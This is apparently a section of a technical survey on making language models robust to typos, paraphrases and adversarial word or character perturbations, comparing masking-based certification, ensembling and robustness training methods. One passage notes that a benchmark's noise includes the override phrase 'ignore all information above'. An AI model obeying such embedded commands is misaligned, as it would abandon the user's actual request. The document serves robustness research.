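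Zeng, Yu and colleagues tested five open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using four ways of mapping tokens. Adding CoRE to a plain ensemble raised the average score by 1.3 points when the ensemble combined the two best models for each benchmark, and by 2.8 points when it combined the best three.

Much of that gain only undoes harm from the ensembling itself. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the best single model scored 72.1. A plain ensemble of three models scored 59.6 with one of the mappings, and CoRE raised that to 72.9. Choosing the best single model for each benchmark would have given an average of 65.3 over all six. CoRE averaged 65.7 with three models and 65.1 with two, so it gained at most 0.4 points, which is little for the extra computation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, no version of CoRE matched the best single model.

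The paper's robustness tests introduce faults into the combining process. When the team corrupted 20% of the token map, plain ensembles lost 4.3 points on average and CoRE lost 0.4. When it added random noise to the probabilities, the losses were 2.6 and 0.5. These tests don't change the input text, so they don't show whether a mix of models handles typos better. CoRE also needs every model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

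### Random masking and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing varies the sample itself. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) develops a form of it for images. The system makes many copies of an image, hides most of the pixels in each at random, classifies the copies and takes a vote. On pictures of handwritten digits, with 45 of 784 pixels kept in each copy, it could guarantee for more than half the images that no change to eight or fewer pixels would alter the label.

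Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text with their method RanMASK, described in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*.

1. Keep k randomly chosen words of the text and replace the rest with blanks.
2. Have a classifier label the result.
3. Repeat with many new random choices.
4. Return the most common label.

In their example, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". Each masked copy keeps three of the five words. The classifier labels "I ___ like ___ movie" positive, "I truly ___ this ___" negative and "I ___ ___ this movie" neutral. It labels two more copies positive, so positive wins with three of the five votes.

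The guarantee comes from counting copies. Let the text have h words, and let an attacker change d of them. C(h, k), the number of ways to choose k words from h, is the number of possible copies. A copy escapes the attack if all its kept words are among the h − d unchanged ones, and C(h − d, k) copies do. The share of copies containing at least one changed word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

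A copy that contains none of the attacker's words is identical to the one the clean text would have produced, so it gets the same label. In the worst case, all the remaining copies switch from the right label to a wrong one. If p is the share of the clean text's copies that get the right label, at least p − Δ still get it after the attack. As long as p − Δ is above 0.5, the right label keeps the majority, whatever the attacker writes in place of the d words.

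If a text has ten words and each copy keeps three, there are 120 possible copies. Changing one word affects 36 of them (30%), and changing two affects 64 (53.3%). To certify the text against any one-word change, more than 80% of the clean copies must get the right label. The text can never be certified against two changes, because even a unanimous vote could fall to 46.7%.

| Words kept out of ten | Copies reached by one change | Right votes needed | Copies reached by two changes | Right votes needed |
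|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | over 60% | 20% | over 70% |
| 2 | 20% | over 70% | 37.8% | over 87.8% |
| 3 | 30% | over 80% | 53.3% | impossible |
| 5 | 50% | impossible | 77.8% | impossible |

Hiding more words lets the guarantee cover more changed words but leaves the classifier less text to work with. *MaskPure* (2024) reports this trade-off for RanMASK on AG News, a dataset of news items classified into four topics. With 40% of the words hidden, accuracy was 96.2% and the median guarantee covered one changed word. With 90% hidden, accuracy was 91.1% and the median guarantee covered five. On the film reviews of SST-2, Zeng, Xu and colleagues obtained a guarantee covering only two changed words. A news item usually contains many words that point to its topic, while a review's verdict may depend on a single word.

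Checking every copy is rarely possible, since there are about 138 billion ways to hide half the words in a 40-word text. RanMASK samples some copies and computes a cautious lower limit for p, the share of all copies that get the right label. For example, if 900 of 1,000 sampled copies get the right label, p is at least about 88% with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds with the same confidence.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues also tighten the bound. An attack can only take away votes that were correct before it, so they subtract βΔ instead of Δ, where β is the share of correct votes among the clean copies that contain at least one of the attacked words. The defender doesn't know which words an attacker will choose, so RanMASK approximates β with p, the share of correct votes among all copies.

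That approximation can certify a text that isn't safe. Suppose a ten-word review has one telling word, each copy keeps three words, and 75% of the copies get the right label, including all of the 30% that contain the telling word. The approximation gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.525, which passes. But an attacker who changes the telling word may reduce the share of correct votes to 45%. Levine and Feizi in effect set β to 1, which gives the correct worst case of 0.45, so the text would not be certified.

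### Filling the blanks before the vote

RanMASK trains its classifier on text with blanks. Operators often can't train a large language model this way, and a model without that training may handle such text badly. In SelfDenoise, from *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), the model first fills the blanks in each copy, guided by worked examples, and then classifies the completed sentence. In a later version, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* by Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), the system deletes the blanks instead of filling them when the masking rate exceeds 60%, because a model given so few words may produce a sentence with a different meaning.

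The counting argument still works because filling comes after masking. When masking hides every changed word, the clean and attacked texts produce the same masked copy, so the model treats that copy the same way in both cases.

Masking, like perplexity smoothing, discards the letters of a damaged word. When the system hides "w0rthwhile" in "A w0rthwhile way to spend two hours", the model could fill the gap with "pleasant" or "tedious". The vote helps only if such guesses are right more often than wrong.

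Both papers report the same tests on Alpaca, an open model from 2023. The attacks could change up to 10% of the words in a sample and targeted each defended system directly. TextBugger is another attack that misspells or replaces words, and SAFER is a smoothing method that swaps words for synonyms instead of hiding them.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Under DeepWordBug | Under TextBugger |
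|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | No defence | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| SST-2 | SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News | No defence | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News | SAFER | 83.0% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| AG News | SelfDenoise | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

Without training on masked text, RanMASK was hardly better than no defence under DeepWordBug, and on AG News it was slightly worse. Accuracy rose substantially only when the model filled in the masked words, so this repair seems to have contributed much of the benefit. The comparison doesn't include repair without a vote, so the vote's own contribution is unknown.

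Under DeepWordBug, the gains over the next-best method were 7.5 and 11.5 percentage points, which the papers report in relative terms as 13.2% and 19.7%. SelfDenoise also certified more texts than RanMASK at every level of perturbation from 1% to 10% of the words. At 5%, the papers report that its certified accuracy was higher by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News, but they don't make clear whether these figures are also relative.

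SelfDenoise is slow because it makes two calls for each copy, one to fill the blanks and another to classify the result. With 100 copies, a single review takes 200 calls. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation. Researchers have continued to work on random masking, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank documents.

### What the guarantee leaves out

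The guarantee covers words replaced or misspelt in place. It compares two texts position by position and assumes they have the same number of words. Inserting or deleting a word at the start of a text shifts all the others, so nearly every position may count as changed. A stray space that splits a word in two, which is common in typed messages, has the same effect. A rephrased sentence usually differs in too many places for a useful certificate.

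Even ordinary typing errors can exceed the limit. In the typo version of the patient messages that Gourabathina and colleagues tested, 3% of letters were wrong. At that rate, a 100-word message of five-letter words would contain about 14 damaged words. If each copy kept only ten of the 100 words, about 80% of the copies would still contain at least one damaged word, which is far too many to certify. The method also needs a fixed set of labels to count, so free-form medical advice would first have to be reduced to categories such as "stay at home" and "come in".

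A text without a certificate may still be safe in practice, because the bound assumes that every copy containing a changed word gets a wrong label. In the example from Zeng, Xu and colleagues, at least one of the two changed words appears in 90% of the possible copies of the five-word sentence, but the vote was still positive.

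## Training the model to answer noisy and clean input alike

Training changes the model's parameters so that it gives the same answer to a perturbed input as to the clean one. The operator does this work before deploying the model, and it adds no computation to each answer afterward. Repairing samples or voting adds computation for every new message.

A trained model also needs no repair step that could distort the request. It receives the damaged word itself, along with the rest of the message, and can consider different readings while producing the answer. This is arguably the best reason to prefer training, because it may improve answers as well as reduce computation.

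The operator must repeat the training whenever a new model replaces the old one. Comparisons of running time can also make training look better than it is. Yang and colleagues report that BATprompt adds 16 seconds per sample and that PromptAgent, a program that searches for a better instruction, adds over an hour, while their own training method, CoIPO, adds no time. But both of those methods rewrite the instruction, so an operator could run them once and reuse the result.

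### Noise in the training data

The simplest robustness training damages some training examples and changes nothing else. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tried this during instruction tuning, when a model that has only learned to continue text learns to follow requests. They combined 122,806 examples from three public datasets and damaged the instructions but not the samples or the correct responses.

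They used six kinds of damage. One removes all the stop words, so "Translate the sentence into French" becomes "Translate sentence French". The other five shuffle, delete, replace, insert or misspell about a quarter of the words. They made five training sets, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions damaged, and trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1 on each. They then damaged the instructions of three benchmarks in the same six ways. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, with every benchmark instruction damaged.

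| Benchmark | Model | No instruction tuning | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on damaged instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen 7B | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | Llama 8B | 60.8% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| MMLU | Llama 70B | 68.5% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| MMLU | Qwen 72B | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.6% |
| BBH | Qwen 7B | 54.9% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| BBH | Llama 8B | 55.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| BBH | Llama 70B | 68.1% | 70.1% | 70.8% |
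| BBH | Qwen 72B | 68.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

Models tuned on damaged instructions were 0.8 points more accurate on average than models tuned on clean ones. The largest gain, 3.2 points for Qwen 7B on BBH, recovers only part of the accuracy that the model lost when tuned on clean instructions. Most of the other gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but those for MMLU with clean instructions are all zero, which suggests that they repeated the evaluation and not the training. Retraining on the same data might shift the scores by a few tenths of a point in either direction.

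This training prevents only a small part of the loss that noise causes. On MMLU, damaged instructions lowered the larger Llama model's score by 6.7 points after clean tuning and 5.8 points after noisy tuning. No training could recover all of that loss, because some noise removes words that define the task. One BBH question asks which sentence has the correct adjective order. With "sentence" and "order" deleted, it became "Which has the correct adjective", and the model answered wrongly, though it correctly answered similar questions with misspellings or missing stop words.

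The results on GSM8K, the third benchmark, are hard to interpret. Qwen 7B, tuned on clean instructions, scored 80.6% with clean test instructions, 12.6% with a quarter of them damaged, and 44.6% with all of them damaged. From a quarter upwards, accuracy rises almost in proportion to the share of damaged instructions, when it ought to fall. This would happen if the scoring gave credit only for the damaged items. Alajrami and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and until someone does, these scores are poor evidence about robustness.

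Training on damaged instructions at least seems to do little harm. When the test instructions were clean, it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks. Llama 8B even scored higher on BBH after training on one of the datasets with all the words in every instruction shuffled (62.3%) than after training on the intact version (60.9%).

Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the model may infer the task largely from the sample. That would make it less sensitive to typos in the instruction, but it might also make it follow the instruction less closely. If the sample is a film review, a model could learn to judge its sentiment even when the user asks who directed the film.

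They also offer a theoretical reason to expect benefits, citing Chris Bishop's proof from 1995 that training with noise acts as a form of regularisation, meaning a restraint that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Let f(x) be the output for input x, y the correct output, and ε random noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each component. Once the model fits the data well, the average squared error on noisy inputs is

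average of (f(x + ε) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² × ‖∇f(x)‖²

The last term measures how sharply the output changes as the input changes. Minimising error on noisy inputs therefore also makes the model less sensitive to small changes. The proof assumes small changes to continuous numbers, but deleting a quarter of the words is a large change, so the result is only an analogy for text.

### Many wordings of one task

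Besides being sensitive to typos, a model can depend on phrasings it saw in training. In *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2024) collected new instructions for standard tasks from 36 graduate students in language processing. Five instruction-tuned models scored between 2.2 and 5.6 points lower on average with these instructions than with familiar ones. The largest Flan-T5 model even did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one.

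An obvious remedy is to train on many wordings. PAFT (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning) first uses language models to write a large pool of templates for a task. During training it repeatedly picks a new template at random, so the model sees the same kind of sample under many instructions. The training objective stays the same. Since the template doesn't indicate which answer is right, relying on its exact words no longer helps the model.

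Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, measured the effect of training on paraphrased instructions. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on 700 tasks, with one instruction and 100 samples per task, to fine-tuning with ten paraphrased instructions and ten samples per task. Both used 100 training examples per task, so extra data can't explain the difference in results.

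For the test, GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of the instruction for each of 56 other tasks and judged whether the model's answers to them agreed. The consistency rate is the share of answer pairs that agree. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so if nine agree and one differs, the rate is 36/45, or 0.8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, from 0.649 to 0.709, and fine-tuning with paraphrases raised it to 0.775. For three other models, the paraphrases added 0.008 to 0.025.

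A model that always gives the same wrong answer would have a perfect consistency rate, so accuracy needs a separate check. Zhao and colleagues used ROUGE-1, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Paraphrases made Vicuna-7B's answers more alike but raised their ROUGE-1 score only from 0.378 to 0.389.

Too much variety can also hurt when the number of training examples is limited. Zhao and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and found that results improved when they raised the number of instructions per task from one to ten. With 20 or 30 instructions, results got worse again, probably because each task then had too few samples.

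Sun and colleagues found that training on paraphrases can make a model much worse. They trained all the parameters of two instruction-tuned models on about a thousand examples with paraphrases by GPT-4. On new instructions from BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Flan-T5-3B fell from 51.9% to 42.3% and Alpaca-7B from 42.9% to 42.1%. Training every parameter on a small dataset can overwrite earlier learning, which may explain why their result differs from Zhao and colleagues'.

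### Pulling hidden vectors together

Training on noisy data gives the model the right answer for each version of a text, but no signal that the clean and noisy versions are equivalent. An added objective can supply that signal. One such objective, representation alignment, trains the model to produce similar hidden vectors for both versions.

The two texts usually have different numbers of tokens, so their vectors don't match up one to one. The version that Agrawal and colleagues tested takes the vectors at a middle layer and averages them over all the tokens, which gives one vector for each text. If m(x) is the average for the clean text and m(x′) the average for the perturbed text, the loss is the cosine distance between them:

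loss = 1 − (m(x) · m(x′)) ÷ (‖m(x)‖ × ‖m(x′)‖)

The loss is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. This training requires only pairs of perturbed and clean text, such as those in AdvMix, without the correct answers. The middle layers are a sensible place to intervene, because the later layers can then work with vectors like those they receive for clean text.

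The easiest way to minimise an objective that only pulls vectors together is to give every input the same vector. The loss would then be zero for every pair, but the model could no longer tell a request for a summary from a request for a translation. Training would probably stop well short of this, but each step that makes the vectors less sensitive to typos may also make them less sensitive to small changes that alter the meaning. For example, "stop taking the tablets" and "start taking the tablets" are three single-character edits apart. Averaging adds to the risk because one decisive word has little influence on the average of a long text.

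Faulty training pairs make this worse because they can teach the model to treat instructions with different meanings, such as "calculate the answer" and "calculate the sum", as equivalent.

### Matching the output probabilities

Consistency regularisation compares the model's outputs, rather than its hidden vectors, on clean and perturbed input. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 90% for a review with a clean instruction and 60% with a perturbed one. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of the correct label in each case. Consistency regularisation adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the two predictions.

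A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p/q)

If p is the clean output and q is the perturbed one, the KL divergence in the example is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. Swapping p and q gives 0.311. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single badly damaged example can dominate a training step.

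PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) avoids both problems with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each output with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The penalty is 0.063 in the example, whichever output comes first, and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693). PPCL multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the ordinary loss on the correct answers.

The ordinary loss has to stay because the agreement penalty would also fall to zero if both outputs met at 75%, which would make the clean answer less certain, or if the model gave the same probabilities to every review. The correct labels rule out such solutions wherever the training tasks require different answers, but they don't protect distinctions that those tasks never test.

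Sun and colleagues used a penalty of this kind before most of the methods described here. They describe their aim as bringing internal representations closer together, but the loss they wrote acts on the output probabilities:

L = (1 − λ) × L_CE + λ × L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary loss with the original instruction, L_KL is the average KL divergence between the outputs for paraphrased and original instructions, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Training left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input as if they were extra words.

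On the new BIG-bench instructions, this raised Flan-T5-3B from 51.9% to 53.7% and Alpaca-7B from 42.9% to 46.6%. A soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases without the KL term gained only 0.2 and 0.1 points. So the KL penalty produced nearly all of the improvement, at least when only the soft prompt was trained.

It is less clear that the gains came from closer representations. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on the group of BIG-bench tasks where the distance between new and familiar instructions shrank most, but it also rose by 0.4 points on another group where the distance grew slightly. Before the training, the model had tended to do worse on instructions further from familiar ones, but the relationship was weak (p = 0.08).

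Zhao and colleagues had a different way to avoid agreement on wrong answers. In a second stage after fine-tuning on paraphrases, the model answers the same question under ten wordings and then grades its own answers, with the reference answer in view. An answer of the wrong type gets 0, a wrong answer of the right type 1, and a correct answer 2. The model then learns from pairs of a correct answer and a worse one, with the loss

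max(0, log-probability of the worse answer − log-probability of the correct answer)

plus the ordinary loss on the best answer. Every wording therefore pulls towards a correct answer, and never towards a compromise. This raised Vicuna-7B's consistency rate from 0.775 to 0.830 and its ROUGE-1 from 0.389 to 0.419, a larger gain in quality than the paraphrases had brought. It depends on good grading, however. When the original Vicuna-13B graded answers in place of its fine-tuned version, ROUGE-1 was 0.396, lower than the 0.413 it had reached without the second stage.

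### Pushing different requests apart

Contrastive training tackles the collapse of hidden vectors directly. It pulls versions of the same request together and pushes different requests apart. CoIN (contrastive instruction tuning), which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with the model's final hidden vectors. With one different request for comparison, the usual form of such a loss is

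loss = −ln[exp(s₁/τ) ÷ (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))]

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity between two versions of the same request, s₂ is the similarity to the different request, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between them. With τ = 0.05, s₁ = 0.9 and s₂ = 0.8, the loss is 0.127. If the model gave every input the same vector, s₁ and s₂ would be equal and the loss would be 0.693, so this collapse no longer minimizes the loss.

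This protection depends on which requests the model is trained to tell apart. A model can easily learn to separate a sentiment question from a translation request, but that doesn't teach it to distinguish "stop taking" from "start taking". To learn that, it would need training data with pairs of requests that look alike but mean different things.

### How CoIPO works

CoIPO applies the contrastive idea to output probabilities. Its name combines contrastive learning with "inverse direct preference optimization". Direct preference optimization is a common training method that compares a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. CoIPO inverts this by comparing different prompts for the same answer.

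1. Take a clean prompt, a perturbed version of it, and a clean prompt for some other task.
2. Append the correct answer to the first prompt, such as "positive", to all three.
3. At each token of that answer, record the probabilities that the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary.
4. Adjust the model so that the perturbed prompt's probabilities move closer to the clean prompt's and further from the unrelated prompt's.

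With "noisy", "clean" and "other" standing for the three sets of probabilities, the loss, summed over the tokens of the answer, is

L = KL(noisy ‖ clean) − KL(noisy ‖ other)

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 90% after the clean prompt, 60% after the noisy one and 50% after the unrelated one, and gives the rest to "negative". The loss is 0.311 − 0.020 = 0.291. If training raises the probability after the noisy prompt to 88% and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss falls to 0.002 − 0.326 = −0.324.

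Yang and colleagues justify the loss theoretically using mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. They show that minimising the loss maximises an estimate of how much more the right prompt tells us about the answer than the unrelated prompt does. But the estimate uses the model's own predictions in place of the true probabilities. The argument offers a way to interpret the loss but doesn't prove that answers will become more accurate.

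The loss as printed also doesn't reward the correct answer. If the clean and noisy prompts both lead to the same wrong label, the first term is zero. The listed settings include a "contrastive loss ratio" of 1,000, so the software may add the ordinary loss as well. The second term has no limit, so the model can keep lowering the loss by making its outputs for unrelated prompts more extreme. The unrelated prompt may also have the same correct answer, since many of the training tasks end in "yes" or "no". If both answers are "no", the loss pushes the model's output for the unrelated prompt away from the right answer. Yang and colleagues don't mention any rule to prevent this.

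### Results on NoisyPromptBench

Yang and colleagues trained on 25 datasets from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks written as instructions, pairing each clean prompt with a perturbed one. For testing, they adapted PromptBench into NoisyPromptBench, which has five classification datasets (MNLI, QNLI, MRPC, SST-2 and QQP, the Quora duplicate-question task) with eight clean templates each. The noise is random rather than found by search, and consists of four to eight character edits or word substitutions, or one or two pieces of irrelevant text.

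Even a careful reader could not undo some of this noise. In one example, word substitution changes "if its grammar is" to "if ses typist is". One of the irrelevant additions, "ignore all information above", is a competing command. The clean templates for QNLI also contain an error. They list the labels as "entailment" and "not_equivalent", but the dataset's second label is "not_entailment".

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five datasets, first with clean templates and then averaged over the four types of noise. The Llama model is Alpaca, which is based on the first Llama 7B. "Plain fine-tuning" means ordinary training on the perturbed prompts with their correct answers.

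| Model | Untuned | Plain fine-tuning | CoIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 55.1 / 44.5 | 57.3 / 54.1 | 61.9 / 57.8 | 67.0 / 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.3 / 71.5 | 77.9 / 76.6 | 82.9 / 81.1 | 83.9 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.0 / 76.8 | 80.2 / 79.7 | 74.9 / 71.1 | 85.0 / 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.2 / 79.5 | 84.2 / 84.0 | 82.8 / 81.5 | 85.4 / 84.9 |

Yang and colleagues report slightly higher averages because they include the clean scores. On Llama, the averages are 63.90 for CoIPO, 58.60 for CoIN and 54.72 for plain fine-tuning, and on Qwen2.5 7B they are 83.45, 81.48 and 76.85.

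CoIPO has the highest average in every row, with and without noise, but most of its lead is already there on clean text. On Llama, it beats CoIN by 5.1 points with clean templates and by 5.3 with noisy ones, so only 0.2 points of the lead come from better resistance to noise. Its lead over plain fine-tuning on the same model shrinks from 9.7 points to 9.0, because noise lowers CoIPO's average by 3.88 points and plain fine-tuning's by only 3.20. CoIN's average drops by 4.08. On Qwen2.5 7B, the drops are 0.54 points for CoIPO, 1.81 for CoIN and 1.36 for plain fine-tuning, which is better evidence of robustness, but on both models CoIPO mainly makes the classifier more accurate.

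Plain fine-tuning on Llama is also a suspiciously weak baseline. It lowered clean accuracy from 62.0% to 41.0% on MRPC and from 52.5% to 46.5% on QNLI. Both are two-way tasks, so these scores are worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the model answered in the wrong format, such as the "yes" or "no" of the training data where the test required "equivalent" or "not_equivalent". If so, part of CoIPO's large lead on Llama comes from better use of labels and has little to do with noise.

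Even CoIPO didn't make Llama robust on every task. On QQP, character edits cut the CoIPO-trained model's accuracy from 66.0% to 48.5%, below the 51.0% that plain fine-tuning reached under the same noise.

CoIPO's average advantage over plain fine-tuning in the paper shrinks as the models grow, from 6.6 points at 7B to 4.1 at 14B and 1.0 at 72B. At 72B, noise lowers the score of plain fine-tuning by only 0.2 points and that of CoIPO by 0.6. The listed settings include a single random seed and 300 evaluation samples. If that means 300 per dataset, a score near 85% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Differences between methods are somewhat more certain than that because every method is tested on the same samples, but a one-point lead from a single training run is weak evidence.

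CoIN does badly on the larger models, falling below the untuned model at 14B and below plain fine-tuning at 72B. Yang and colleagues ran CoIN themselves with their own settings, and they don't discuss these results. The cause may be a weakness of pulling final hidden vectors together, or only a poor choice of settings for those sizes.

A version of CoIPO that drops the KL divergence and directly compares the log-probabilities of the correct answer under two prompts averaged 62.72 on Llama and 82.86 on Qwen2.5 7B. It achieved about nine tenths of CoIPO's gain over plain fine-tuning. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing how probable the correct answer is under each prompt, and the full contrastive loss adds about a point or less.

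Yang and colleagues also checked whether CoIPO damaged other abilities. On GSM8K, it raised the scores of the three Qwen models by 4 to 9 points over their untuned versions and lowered Llama's by 0.9. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 35.6% to 32.8%, while the two larger models improved. These results show no sign that the models lost the ability to tell requests apart, but none of the tests measures confusion between very similar requests.

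### What the training data shares with the test

The training data contains the same four types of noise as the test, so the results don't show how CoIPO handles an unfamiliar kind, such as the errors of a speech recogniser. The tasks also overlap, since the one training example that Yang and colleagues print comes from QQP, one of the five test datasets. They selected 25 training datasets from FLAN, which includes the other four test datasets, but they don't list their selection. The untuned models had no such training, so part of CoIPO's improvement over them must come from practice on the tasks. There is no version fine-tuned on clean prompts alone, so nobody can tell how much.

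The same printed example has noise inside the sample, where the question reads "How can I make my and 1+1=2 hair grow?" CoIPO may therefore also help with noisy samples, which are the more common problem in practice, but the benchmark perturbs only the templates, so these results don't measure that.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare CoIPO with PromptAgent and BATprompt, the two methods that rewrite the instruction. They report an average of 83.5% for CoIPO over all five datasets, but their 39.6% average for PromptAgent comes from MRPC alone. On MRPC, CoIPO averaged 77.6% and the untuned model alone got 58.1%. PromptAgent, as run in this test, therefore made results considerably worse, which makes it a very weak baseline.

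BATprompt averaged 73.4% under noise, against 83.3% for CoIPO and 76.6% for plain fine-tuning. It rewrites instructions without training the model on the tasks, so this comparison also mixes the effect of task training with the effect of robustness. Giving BATprompt's rewritten instructions to a fine-tuned model would have been a closer comparison. Yang and colleagues didn't test that combination, self-denoising, or a spell checker.

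## Which approach wins in direct comparisons

Few studies use the same noisy input to compare repair, ensembling and training. Researchers usually compare a new method with others of the same kind. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested CoIPO mainly against other training methods.

Two studies from 2025 compare different kinds of methods. Agrawal and colleagues corrupted the words in instructions and found that repair worked best. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues changed only the formatting and got the best results by correcting the model's output probabilities, but they didn't test repair. A September 2026 study of programming requests includes both repair and training, and its most successful method combines the two.

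### Damaged instructions

Agrawal and colleagues ran every method on two open models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, and three tasks, CoLA, QNLI and SST-2. They took six instructions per task from PromptBench. Three simply state the task, and three also give the model a role, such as "a sentiment classifier" or "a language expert". They altered each instruction separately with two search-based attacks, TextFooler for words and DeepWordBug for characters, and left the samples clean. This gave 72 combinations of model, task, instruction and attack for each method.

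| Method | PDR, word substitution | PDR, character edits | Reduction in average PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.174 | 0.077 | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | −16.3% |
| Ensembling (five sampled repairs) | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising, single pass | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, iterative | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% |
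| Supervised denoising, iterative | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% |

Untrained repair does best on character edits, where a single pass removes 79% of the damage. At a clean accuracy of 80%, its PDR of 0.016 means a loss of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for supervised denoising, 3.0 for ensembling and 4.2 for alignment.

The methods rank differently on word substitution. A single pass removes only 25% of the damage, the same as ensembling. Alignment beats both untrained repairers, and only supervised denoising removes more than half. Supervised denoising leads overall because word substitution does more than twice as much damage as character edits and so counts more in the average. An operator who expects mostly typing errors would do better with the untrained version, at least on these models.

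Agrawal and colleagues also measured how much the meaning of each damaged instruction differed from the original. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. By this measure, TextFooler changed the instructions more than DeepWordBug did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that alignment and ensembling are effective when the meaning has changed substantially but may not suit subtler damage. The results support this for alignment, but ensembling only ties with single-pass repair on word substitution, so there is little reason to generate the extra answers it requires.

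Instructions that were less similar to the originals caused larger performance drops. The correlation between similarity and PDR was −0.70 for character edits and −0.55 for word substitution. The link may be stronger for typos because an embedding model receives the same kind of unfamiliar fragments as the answering model. A human reader takes "Evaluane" to mean "Evaluate", but the similarity score may partly measure how badly the misspelling breaks up the word.

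The results also vary by model and task. Without a defense, Llama 3 had a much higher PDR than Flan-T5 (0.192 against 0.059), so it largely determines the averages. Training the repairer lowered Llama 3's PDR from 0.119 with iterative self-denoising to 0.082, but made no difference on Flan-T5, where both versions had a PDR of 0.021. On CoLA, alignment (0.052), iterative self-denoising (0.053) and supervised denoising (0.055) were nearly equal. Supervised denoising leads overall because of its results on QNLI, where its PDR was 0.062 and the next-best method's was 0.085, and on SST-2, where the figures were 0.036 and 0.065.

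### The best repairer is a trained one

The study is useful mainly as evidence about what to train a model to do. It isn't evidence against training, since the overall winner is itself a fine-tuned model. Agrawal and colleagues trained the supervised repairer and the aligned model on the same 2,882 pairs from AdvMix, with LoRA matrices in the same places and the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The repairer, which learned to write out the clean text, reduced average PDR by 59.2%, while the aligned model, which learned to match the clean text's hidden vectors, reduced it by 33.8%.

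The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the repairer also gets worked examples and several passes at the text before the model answers, whereas the aligned model answers at once. Without a result for a single pass of the trained repairer, we can't tell how much the repeated passes contribute.

The alignment method may also be capable of better results than those reported. Agrawal and colleagues matched vectors at layer 16 of Llama 3's 32 layers and at the end of Flan-T5's encoder. They chose these points as a compromise between basic and contextual meaning, and they report no results for other layers. To keep all inputs from collapsing to a single vector, they switched the LoRA matrices off for clean text during training, so that only the vectors for damaged text could move towards the fixed clean ones.

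Both trained methods had practised on the two attacks in the test, which makes the untrained repairer's win on character edits more impressive.

Alignment is the only method in the study that trains the answering model to tolerate noise. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on damaged instructions paired with the correct answers, or a penalty on differences between output probabilities. Repair therefore beat one form of robustness training, but these results don't show whether it would beat the others.

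The models were also small and are now old, all three tasks involved classification, and only the instructions were damaged. Agrawal and colleagues suggest studying larger models, other kinds of tasks and rephrased instructions in later work.

### Changes of format only

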